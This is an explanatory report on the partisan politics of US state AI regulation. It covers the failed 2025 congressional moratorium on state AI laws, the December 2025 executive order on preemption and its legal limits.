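In Idaho, Republican representative Greg Chaney proposed rules for software that helps judges decide whom to release before trial. His bill originally required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents disputed that racial bias was a problem, so Chaney argued instead that the public had a right to see how the software worked. Legislators removed the bias requirement, and the bill then passed unanimously. Bail bond companies, which would lose business if courts released more people without bail, also backed the bill and helped draft it.

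In Illinois, both parties backed a 2019 law that made employers tell job applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, Democrats proposed requiring some of those employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against the measure, even though it had no penalties.

Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over a bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. A year later, some of the same Republicans supported arguably stricter limits on the use of facial recognition by police and schools. Many insurers had testified against the 2021 bill. In 2022, academics were the largest group of witnesses, and only two people spoke against the measure.

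These cases suggest that Republicans object less to regulating AI than to treating it as a question of race or to imposing costs on established businesses. But Jacobson and colleagues chose only measures that became law, so the cases cannot show how often party conflict defeats a bill.

Researchers surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. Of the 7,355 they contacted, 129 replied. About 65% of respondents thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Because only about 2% of those contacted replied, the survey may overrepresent legislators who were already interested in AI.

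### Counting bills instead of votes

Democrats introduce many more AI bills than Republicans. *How different states are approaching AI* (Dawson, Desouza and colleagues, 2025) counted 260 AI bills introduced in 2025 by 27 June, of which 173 came from Democrats, 84 from Republicans and three from both parties. Since Democrats hold a little under half of all state legislative seats, they introduced roughly two and a half times as many bills per member as Republicans.

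The largest group, 53 bills, dealt with sexual deepfakes and child abuse images. Another 33 dealt with elections, and 29 with automated decisions or high-risk AI. Dawson and colleagues found that both parties were interested in banning election deepfakes and child abuse images, while bills that put broad duties on businesses came mostly from Democrats.

Bipartisan sponsorship is more common in other counts. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, found that 32% of the AI laws that states enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties, as did 31% of the 109 enacted in 2026 by 1 July. These shares are not directly comparable with the three bipartisan bills out of 260, because Brennen counted only bills that became law and included every legislator who signed on. When he counted only primary sponsors, the shares fell to 11% in 2025 and 7% in 2026. Primary sponsors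 therefore usually all come from one party, and members of the other may add their names later.

The number of bills is also a poor guide to how much a state regulates. Hayden examined 276 AI-related laws from 2023 to 2025 and found that only 33, from 12 states, put specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI. Many of the rest funded research or training, or set rules for government. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) followed 386 bills until October 2025 and found that 38.6% of those on "responsible governance" passed, compared with 15.5% of those on transparency and trust and an even smaller share of those to protect individuals.

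The number of AI bills in a state may reflect its legislature's resources as well as the majority party's views. Langehennig counted AI bills in 43 states in 2023 and 2024 and found the most in states such as California, New York and Massachusetts. Democrats run these legislatures, which also have long sessions, good salaries and large staffs. Eight of the ten legislatures with the fewest such resources were Republican. North Dakota, Kentucky and Idaho each introduced a single AI bill, which might reflect conservative views, a shortage of staff, or both. Texas, which has a Republican legislature with middling resources, ranked seventh in the number of AI bills.

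Some evidence suggests that the parties' interests have moved closer. The *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, by Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues, described "deepening partisanship" in state technology policy as a whole, with Democrats favouring privacy and antitrust laws and Republicans favouring online child safety. By July 2026 Brennen saw more overlap on AI. Six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control had passed laws on companion chatbots that year. The parties still disagreed about details, with Republicans more likely to want strict age checks.

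### Why one-party control makes votes a weak test

In 2024, 40 states had a "trifecta", in which one party holds the governorship and both legislative chambers. These states passed 89% of that year's technology laws, according to *State lawmakers pass more than 200 tech policy laws in 2024* by NYU's Center on Technology Policy.

A majority party in such a state can usually pass a bill without the minority's votes, so members of the minority can vote to please their supporters without changing the result. As in Congress, the majority can also prevent floor votes on bills that divide its members.

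The absence of broad algorithmic discrimination laws in Republican states is weak evidence of a party divide, because Democratic legislatures did not pass any in 2025 either. Brennen and colleagues found that all of the dozens of such bills introduced nationwide that year failed. Dawson and colleagues report that bills closely modelled on Colorado's law died in committee in Georgia and Iowa, where Republicans control the legislature, and in Maryland, where Democrats do.

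Votes are most informative when the minority could safely have objected and chose not to, as when New York's Senate Republicans passed up an easy chance to attack the RAISE Act, a Democratic bill. But the act had attracted far less public attention by June 2025 than it did after the December 2025 order, so their votes may be weak evidence of how Republicans would treat a similar bill now.

### What local officials thought in 2022 and 2023

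Surveys can cover policies that never reach a vote. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-wave survey of elected officials from counties, towns and cities across the country. The first wave received 524 responses in spring 2022, and the second received 504 in May and June 2023, after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

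| Officials who agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| Party gap (percentage points) | 32 | 16 |

Support rose by 25 points among Republicans and 9 among Democrats, halving the gap between the parties. The release of ChatGPT is a plausible cause, but the survey cannot isolate its effect because much else happened in the same year, including a surge of news about AI's risks.

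Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about what AI would do. Across the whole sample, 83% expected more surveillance and 69% more misinformation. The parties differed more over what government should do. Democrats were more supportive of both auditing hiring systems for bias and rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair. The question about these rules combined safety with fairness, so the answers can't show whether Republicans objected to one more than the other.

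These results predate Biden's order, the state AI laws of 2024 and 2025, and the national parties' opposing positions on AI. They show that in mid-2023 most Republicans in local office accepted some government regulation of AI.

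## Why did Congress refuse to block state AI laws in 2025?

Congress refused mainly because Republicans disagreed among themselves. Republican leaders in Washington tried twice in 2025 to preempt state AI laws. Their first attempt, a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill, failed in July after Republican governors and some Republican senators turned against it. The second, in the annual defence bill, failed in December without a vote. Democrats in Congress opposed the moratorium, but with only 47 of the Senate's 100 seats they could not have removed it alone.

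### A ten-year ban in the House budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added the moratorium to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a package of tax and spending changes that Trump wanted. They put it in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernise federal computer systems. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper. It also covered automated decision systems, so it would have affected laws on hiring, housing and government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*.

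Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed removing the ban, which he called an "unprecedented giveaway to Big Tech." Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman, replied that Congress should write a single national standard with support from both parties, although the bill did not contain one. The committee rejected Pallone's proposal 29 to 24, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025). The Carbon Capture Coalition's *5.13.25 House EC Full Committee Reconciliation Markup of Con. Res. 14* (2025) records that members voted along party lines.

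Republicans then narrowed the text to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to the IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The House passed the bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. That vote is poor evidence of members' views on preemption, because the bill also contained Trump's tax and immigration programme.

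### How the Senate tied the ban to broadband money

Republicans used a budget procedure called reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority, without a filibuster. The Senate's Byrd Rule limits such bills to spending and revenue, so a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken the rule.

Ted Cruz therefore rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States would have to pause their AI laws to receive funds from BEAD, the $42.45 billion federal broadband program, to which the bill added $500 million. Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025) reports that Elizabeth MacDonough, the nonpartisan parliamentarian who advises the Senate on its rules, initially accepted this version. Cruz had also set aside $25 million for bulk purchasing of AI infrastructure, and people involved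 told Axios (2025) that this helped the provision qualify as a budget measure.

Senators then disagreed about how much money a state would risk. Cruz said that only the new $500 million was at stake. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, concluded that a court would most likely apply the condition to all $42.45 billion. Divided equally among fifty states, $500 million is only $10 million each, and few states would give up their AI laws for that. Many might do so for an equal share of the full amount, which is about $850 million.

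MacDonough reopened her review and, on 27 June, approved the provision on the condition that it clearly did not affect existing BEAD money, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). Her ruling let the moratorium stay in the bill but removed most of its force.

### Letters from the states

By then, state officials had been writing to Congress for weeks. In May, according to Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort*, 40 attorneys general from both parties warned that the moratorium would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts" against known harms. They feared it would also block parts of general privacy laws, such as a consumer's right to opt out of some automated decisions.

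State legislators then opposed preemption too. Public Citizen's *Congress Should Heed State Lawmakers' Request to Oppose AI Preemption* describes a letter signed by 260 of them, from all fifty states. The signers were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. They made up less than 4% of the country's state legislators, and the even split may partly reflect how the organisers collected names. But the letter does show that opposition was easy to find in both parties.

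The letter that probably mattered most came on 27 June from 17 Republican governors (2025), out of the 27 then in office, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. They praised the rest of the bill and Trump's goal of AI dominance, but objected to waiting ten years for "as-yet-unwritten regulations" from Congress. Ron DeSantis of Florida and Greg Abbott of Texas did not sign.

In their letter, the governors cited Arkansas laws on copyright, personal likeness and sexual images, and a Utah law that makes businesses disclose their use of AI. They cited no law on catastrophic risk or algorithmic discrimination, and no state had an AI safety law in June 2025. The letter is therefore good evidence that many Republicans wanted states to keep their power over AI, but weak evidence about whether they would defend an AI safety law.

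### The Cruz–Blackburn compromise

On 29 June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed on a weaker version. A state that accepted part of the new $500 million would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for five years (Congressional Record, 2025).

The two senators exempted "generally applicable" laws, such as those on deceptive business practices, child online safety, and the use of a person's voice or likeness. Even these laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The exemption would not have covered Colorado's discrimination law, because it was written specifically for AI. It probably would not have covered a law written only for companion chatbots either, even one meant to protect children.

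| Version | Length | States covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| House bill | 10 years | All | The House passed it, 215–214 |
| Senate bill | 10 years | Those taking BEAD money, with the amount in dispute | The Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Cruz–Blackburn | 5 years | Those taking part of the new $500 million | Cruz withdrew it |

Critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* warned that the amendment's vague wording would let technology companies challenge nearly any state law in court. On the evening of 30 June, Blackburn abandoned the deal. She said it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. She did not reject preemption, but wanted Congress first to pass what she described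 as preemptive laws on children's safety and privacy.

### What the 99 to 1 vote measured

Cruz told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" and that it would have passed easily. He blamed its collapse on China, Gavin Newsom and left-wing groups, and did not mention the Republican governors. He then withdrew the compromise and suggested removing the original section by voice vote, since many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." The 99 to 1 vote was recorded only because Blackburn asked for a roll call.

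Early on 1 July, 52 Republicans and all 47 members of the Democratic caucus, including two independents, voted to remove the section. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. The party gap, in percentage points, was:

| 47/47 − 52/53 | = | 100 − 98.1 | = 1.9

Party cohesion scores were 100 for Democrats and 96 for Republicans. Tillis was the only senator who voted for the moratorium. He had sponsored the NO FAKES Act, so he did not oppose AI regulation in general.

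The small gap between the parties' votes overstates how far they agreed. Cruz voted to remove his own moratorium. So did Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican who had argued in May that it was "extraordinarily important" for Washington to set the rules for interstate commerce (Jackson, 2025, *'Big Beautiful' Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*). With every Democrat opposed to the moratorium, four Republican defections were enough to remove it. Once it was clearly going to lose, Republicans who liked it had little to gain from voting to keep it.

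Cruz claimed that the compromise had the votes. If he was right and every Democrat opposed it, at least 50 of the 53 Republicans must have been ready to support it, with Vice President Vance breaking a tie. A vote on it would have shown a party gap of at least 94 points. Cruz had reason to exaggerate his support, and nobody tested his claim. Still, clearly more than one or two Republican senators supported a moratorium that week.

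Republican opponents had practical reasons as well as principled ones. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and some did not want to endanger popular broadband grants. The Senate passed the rest of the budget bill 51 to 50, and Trump signed it on 4 July.

### How strong was the case for preemption?

Supporters of the moratorium said that a "patchwork" of state laws would be expensive to follow. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL, 2025) counted about 550 AI bills in at least 45 states in the 2025 sessions, but most bills fail. Public Citizen estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 existing laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Hayden counted only 33 laws that place specific duties on those who develop or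 use AI.

Compliance costs multiply when states demand different things that each need separate work, such as ten impact assessments in ten formats. They grow much less when one state's rule is stricter than another's, so the number of bills or laws is not a measure of cost. For example, California gives frontier developers 15 days to report most serious incidents and New York gives them 72 hours, so a developer can generally meet both deadlines by meeting New York's. The patchwork argument is stronger for discrimination laws, which can apply to any business that uses AI to hire or lend.

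Small firms have a better complaint in principle, because legal advice costs about the same whether a company has ten employees or ten thousand, so it takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue. This is a good reason to exempt small firms. The California and New York safety laws already use revenue thresholds to exempt small developers from the main duties, so concern for small firms is a weak reason to block those laws.

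Another argument was that one large state could end up regulating the whole country. This is plausible for frontier models, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere rather than building a separate one for California. Texans would then live with rules made by legislators they cannot vote out. How much this matters depends on the rule. If California makes a company publish its safety plan, Texans can read it too and lose little. A ban on releasing a model, like the one in the vetoed SB 1047, could deprive them of a product.

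Supporters also cited competition with China. At a House hearing in May, the Florida Republican Gus Bilirakis said that Congress must not "cede U.S. AI leadership", according to MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill*. Cruz told the Senate that China "hated the deal", but offered no evidence. No state AI safety law was in force at that point, and Colorado's discrimination law was not due to take effect until February 2026, so the argument was a prediction that state laws would slow American developers in the future. Trump also weakened the argument in December, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China.

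### How strong was the case against it?

The best argument against the moratorium was that Congress had nothing to replace the state laws it would block. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, pointed out that a House task force had spent years identifying areas of agreement, but Congress had passed none of the resulting bills, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Blackburn went further and told the Senate that it had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." Her claim was too strong, since Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act that spring, but that Act covers intimate images and would not have replaced state laws on hiring, chatbots or frontier models.

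Supporters answered that a pause would give Congress room to write a national law (Hendrix and Lima-Strong, 2025, *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*). But a pause could just as easily have made Congress less likely to write one. Companies often ask for a federal law to get relief from state ones, and the moratorium would have given them that relief for up to ten years even if Congress did nothing more.

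Child safety was the most persuasive argument politically. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who campaigned with other bereaved parents, said the moratorium would let AI companies sell dangerous products "with no rules and no accountability", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. This overstated the effect of the compromise version, which preserved ordinary lawsuits and general child safety laws if they did not burden AI unduly. But a company could have contested a claim by arguing that it did, and a state could not have passed a law aimed at chatbots in response to a new danger.

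Republican state legislators defended state authority as a principle. In Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation moratorium*, Doug Fiefia of Utah, a former Google employee, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", and Dan Knodl of Wisconsin compared the states to laboratories. Colorado's experience partly supports them, because other states could watch it narrow its discrimination law before deciding whether to copy the law. But a state's experiment has more effect outside its borders when the state regulates the developer of a model that people use nationwide.

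### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025, Sacks and Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual military policy bill. By then they had New York and California particularly in mind, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). California had enacted its AI safety law, and New York's was awaiting the governor's decision. Trump publicly urged Congress to put a federal standard in the defence bill or pass one separately, according to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*.

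The defence bill was likely to become law, but preemption was harder to pass as part of it because, unlike the budget bill, it could be filibustered. Even a united Republican party would have needed seven Democratic votes in the Senate, and Republicans were still divided. Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reports fierce opposition from Democrats and from several Republican lawmakers and governors. On 25 November, a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general again asked Congress to reject a moratorium, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025).

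On 2 December 2025, Scalise said that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption and that Republicans were looking elsewhere, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Nine days later, Trump signed the executive order on preemption, which did not need a vote in Congress.

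## What does the December 2025 executive order direct the government to do?

The December 2025 order directs federal officials to sue states over AI laws that the administration opposes, to look for ways to withhold money from those states, and to draft a bill that would preempt their laws. It does not cancel any state law. Bullock (2025) notes in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* that a president generally cannot do that alone and that the order does not claim to.

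The order does not set up a federal approval process for AI, although Trump suggested otherwise when he signed it. He said that AI developers needed "a central source of approval" and should not have to go to California, New York and Illinois for it, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. California's AI safety law does not require developers to seek approval before releasing a model either. Sacks described the order more accurately as "a statement of principles and a set of tools", as quoted in The Center Square's *GOP lawmakers silent on Trump's EO punishing state AI guardrails*.

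### The policy and the complaints behind it

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), has nine short sections. In the first, Trump argues that fifty sets of state rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, that some state laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some regulate conduct beyond the state's borders.

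Colorado is the only state Trump names in the order. He says its algorithmic discrimination law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Bullock thinks the law is bad, but says nothing in it appears to require an untruthful output.

Section 2, a single sentence, commits the United States to "global AI dominance through a minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". Officials must use this sentence to decide which state laws to challenge, but Trump did not define "minimally burdensome", so they have a great deal of discretion.

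### The duties, officials and deadlines

| Section | Duty | Official responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Set up the AI Litigation Task Force | Attorney general | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Publish an evaluation of state AI laws | Commerce secretary | 11 March 2026 |
| 5(a) | Issue a notice on who can receive remaining BEAD money | Commerce secretary, through the assistant secretary for communications and information | 11 March 2026 |
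| 5(b) | Review other discretionary grants | All federal agencies | None |
| 6 | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models | Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | 90 days after Commerce identifies the laws it objects to |
| 7 | Issue a policy statement on deception and AI | Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Prepare a recommended bill | Special advisor for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the president's science adviser (Kratsios) | None |

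The AI Litigation Task Force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy in section 2. Trump suggested arguing that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but the attorney general can also use any other ground she finds convincing. The commerce argument closely resembles one that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published in September 2025, according to Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*.

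The Commerce Department's evaluation must identify "onerous" state laws and those the task force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it must cover laws that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs", which is Trump's complaint about Colorado. It must also cover laws that may force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution, including the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. This second category could include the AI safety laws of California and New York, since both rely heavily on disclosure. Officials could therefore use the order against rules on catastrophic risk as well as discrimination, even though it never mentions catastrophic risk.

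States with laws on the onerous list would lose BEAD non-deployment funds, the money left over after construction, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for these funds, an average of about $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program. The last version of the moratorium put only new money at risk, while the order threatens money from the program Congress created in 2021. The order covers only the non-deployment funds, although NEPC's *Tomorrow's Mess*, an essay by Casey Mock of Duke University, describes the whole $42 billion as conditional.

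The review of other grants could involve far more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year, and Bullock puts the discretionary share at more than a quarter. Without ordering cuts to these grants, Trump told agencies to determine whether they could require a state not to pass a conflicting AI law or, if it already had one, to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant period.

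The order directs the FCC to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It does not require the commission to adopt the standard.

Trump left the FTC less choice, because the order in effect assumes that preemption occurs and asks the commission to supply the argument. The FTC's statement "must explain the circumstances" in which the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful AI outputs. The reasoning is a form of conflict preemption. If a state makes a company alter a true answer, the altered answer may deceive the customer, which federal law forbids, so the company cannot obey both laws.

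### How the parts were meant to work together

Commerce's list of state laws links most of the order's directives. If Lutnick put Colorado's discrimination law on it, the task force could sue the state, Commerce could deny it BEAD money, and another agency might require it to promise not to enforce the law before paying a grant. In court, government lawyers could cite the FTC's statement as support for preemption. If Lutnick listed California's AI safety law, they might later be able to argue that an FCC standard preempts it.

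The timetable was weak because two steps depended on Commerce's list. The BEAD notice was due the same day as the list, and the FCC's 90 days did not start until Commerce published it. If Lutnick published it on his deadline, the FCC would have until 9 June 2026, and any delay by Commerce would push that date back. The task force could sue without waiting for the list.

These measures were supposed to be temporary. Trump wrote that his administration had to check the worst state laws until a national standard existed. The bill proposed in section 8 of the order was meant to create that standard, and it was the only part of the plan that could displace state laws across the board if Congress passed it.

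Some critics thought the threat would matter more than the lawsuits. Mock argued that the deadlines were well designed to discourage legislators during their 2026 sessions, even if judges later ruled against the administration. Adam Billen of Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, predicted a "chilling effect" even if courts overturned the whole order, according to Michigan Public's *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* (2025).

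The funding threat would affect some states more than others. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued during the moratorium fight that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can afford to go without it. The threat might therefore work best on Republican states, although the only law Trump singled out came from a Democratic one.

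Sacks has a role in every step except the BEAD notice, which depends on a list he helps prepare. Officials must consult him on the lawsuits, the list, the grant review and the work of both commissions, and he co-writes the bill.

### What changed after the draft leaked

On 18 November 2025 Trump complained on social media about "overregulation by the States". *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that his administration circulated a six-page draft order the next day. The draft then stalled amid opposition from many members of Congress, including Republicans, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). A transcription of the draft, *Rumored Trump EO*, allows a direct comparison with the December order.

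| | Draft of 19 November | Signed order |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy" | "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" |
| States criticised by name | California and Colorado | Colorado |
| Catastrophic risk | A "purely speculative suspicion" | Not mentioned |
| Target of the lawsuits | State AI laws | State AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy |
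| Commerce's evaluation | Laws that conflict with the policy | "Onerous" laws that conflict with it and, optionally, laws that help innovation |
| Review of other grants | By each agency | By each agency, in consultation with Sacks |
| Subjects the bill must leave to the states | None | Child safety, data centres, the state's own use of AI, and others to be decided |

Bullock considers the draft and the signed order virtually identical in substance, and the instructions to the FCC and FTC hardly changed. The largest cuts were to the rhetoric. The signed order omits the draft's attack on California's AI safety law and a passage that blamed state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Sacks had made much the same charge against Anthropic in October.

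Bullock saw the deletion as a small win for people worried about catastrophic risk. He thought it lowered the chance that the administration would target California's law from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". It was only a small win because the order kept the passages most useful against the law, those on compelled disclosure and a federal reporting standard.

### Do the exceptions limit the lawsuits?

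Under section 8(b), the recommended bill must not override "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data centre infrastructure, or on how state governments buy and use AI. The section also exempts "other topics as shall be determined", without specifying who will determine them. The data centre exemption excludes "generally applicable permitting reforms", so the bill could still override some state rules on building permits. Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) wrongly listed permitting reform among the protected subjects.

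These limits apply to Sacks and Kratsios when they draft the bill, but not to Congress. The sections on lawsuits, the list and funding contain no similar limits, so the order as written allows the task force to sue a state over a child safety law.

Sacks said at the signing that the administration would not challenge state child safety laws: "Kid safety, we're going to protect." Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Well, At Least the Anti-States’ Rights AI EO Spares AI-CSAM Laws*, also expects officials to follow the exceptions throughout the order. She points out that dozens of states ban AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, and that these bans mostly punish the people who make or share the images rather than AI developers. She argues that suing to overturn them would be politically disastrous. A government with limited staff would also have to choose which laws to challenge, and the broader laws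 of Colorado and California are more obvious targets.

Pfefferkorn's argument is very strong for laws on abuse images but weaker for chatbot laws, which put duties on the companies. A state might, for example, forbid chatbots to give minors accurate information about methods of suicide. Read literally, that law would require a model to alter its truthful outputs, but Pfefferkorn predicts that the administration would leave it alone. Bullock is more doubtful that officials could spare all child safety laws, because the category is vague and states could rewrite other AI laws to fit it.

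Mock, drawing on conversations with governors' offices, accused Sacks of misleading Republican governors about how much the exception covered. Any promise of restraint is only a policy that the administration can change, and under section 9, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

### First reactions by party

Democrats quickly condemned the order. Klobuchar called it "dangerous, and most likely illegal", and Don Beyer of Virginia, co-chair of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, said it violated the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a bill to repeal the order, according to Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025). Scott Wiener, the author of California's AI safety law, promised to fight the administration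 in court if it tried to enforce the order.

Some Democrats exaggerated what Trump had done. In *Rep. Sara Jacobs Blasts Trump’s Executive Order To Block State-Level AI Laws* (2025), Jacobs's office accused him of "eliminating the rules" on technology companies, which the order could not do. Not every Democratic critic wanted to leave AI regulation to the states. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington called the order "overly broad" but asked Congress for a bipartisan national framework, and Lofgren also called for a federal standard.

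The Republicans who objected were mostly outside Congress. Three days before the signing, DeSantis wrote that an executive order "doesn't/can't preempt state legislative action", as the Washington Examiner (2025) reported. Spencer Cox of Utah said on the day of the signing that he would have preferred an order that did not bar state laws. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser with a large following on the populist right, told Axios that Sacks was "completely" misleading the president about preemption.

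Republicans in Congress were much quieter. Cruz attended the signing. Blackburn, who had wanted federal protections to come before preemption, wrote that "President Trump is right" about the need for federal standards and offered to help draft them. The Center Square reported that by the following afternoon no Republican member known for caution about AI had condemned the order. Hawley, who had called the preemption proposal for the defence bill "terrible" the week before, had said nothing about the order, and neither had Ron Johnson of Wisconsin or Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia.

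One day's silence is weak evidence that the moratorium's opponents had changed their minds. The moratorium was a provision in a bill, but attacking the order meant criticizing a decision Trump had just made in public, and no vote forced them to take a side.

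## Can a president override state laws by executive order?

A president cannot override a state law by executive order. The president can tell federal officials to challenge the law in court or to withhold grants from the state, but the law stays in force unless Congress displaces it, a court blocks it, or the state repeals it. The Supremacy Clause puts the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties above state law. Mondaq's *Executive order on AI policy sets up likely litigations* explains that federal regulations can also displace state law, but only if they have the force of law and Congress clearly gave the agency power to make them. The December 2025 order therefore depends on finding another law that already overrides state AI laws, or on using money to persuade states to drop them.

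### Presidents and state law

The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). State courts had convicted 51 Mexican nationals who had not been told that they could ask their consulate for help. An international court found that the United States had broken a treaty by not telling them. President George W. Bush told the state courts to reconsider the cases, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas, 6 to 3. The majority accepted that Bush had compelling reasons but held that only Congress could make the international ruling binding law in the states.

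The best precedent for presidential power is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), which also involved a California disclosure law. California had required insurers to disclose details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court held, 5 to 4, that the law interfered with President Bill Clinton's agreements with Germany and other countries to compensate Holocaust victims. But presidents had long settled such claims with foreign governments, and in *Medellín* the Court confined the precedent to that practice. Trump wrote of a race with "adversaries" in the December 2025 order, but he had no agreement with a foreign country to enforce.

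The order is nonetheless hard to strike down as a whole. In the Federal Register text, section 9 requires officials to act "consistent with applicable law", so the administration can argue that Trump has ordered nothing illegal. States will usually have to wait for an agency to act and then challenge that action.

Congress displaced a whole category of state rules when it passed the Airline Deregulation Act. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* points out that the administration is seeking the same uniformity through litigation and executive coordination alone, so it would have to defeat state AI laws one at a time.

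### Burdens on interstate commerce

LAist's *Trump seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reports that David Sacks suggested the federal government's authority over interstate commerce lets it set state AI laws aside. But the Constitution gives that authority to Congress, which has not used it to displace state AI laws. The task force can instead invoke the dormant Commerce Clause, an implied limit that stops states from interfering with interstate commerce in certain ways even when Congress has not acted.

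Arnold & Porter's *Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a law firm's memo for an industry group, describes how the clause prohibits states from favouring their own businesses over out-of-state ones, regulating conduct wholly outside their borders, or placing a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits.

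The rule against favouring local companies is the core of the doctrine but the part least useful to the administration. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, which sets out Andreessen Horowitz's commerce argument against several state AI laws, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) concede that few recent AI proposals openly discriminate against out-of-state companies. *Trump's Executive Order on AI Might Be a Bridge Too Far*, a conservative commentary in The Daily Signal, likewise says that state AI laws treat local and outside companies equally.

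The leading case on the other two prohibitions is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from farms that kept breeding pigs in cramped stalls, wherever the farms were. Producers from other states argued that California was effectively regulating their farms. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid if it has large effects outside the state.

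States still face some limits on regulating conduct outside their borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota law that controlled the prices drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state. The Supreme Court has not decided how far a state can directly regulate conduct elsewhere that has little effect inside the state.

The justices in the pork case were much less united about the test for excessive burdens, which three wanted to abolish and six kept. The test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court stopped Arizona from making a grower pack its cantaloupes in the state.

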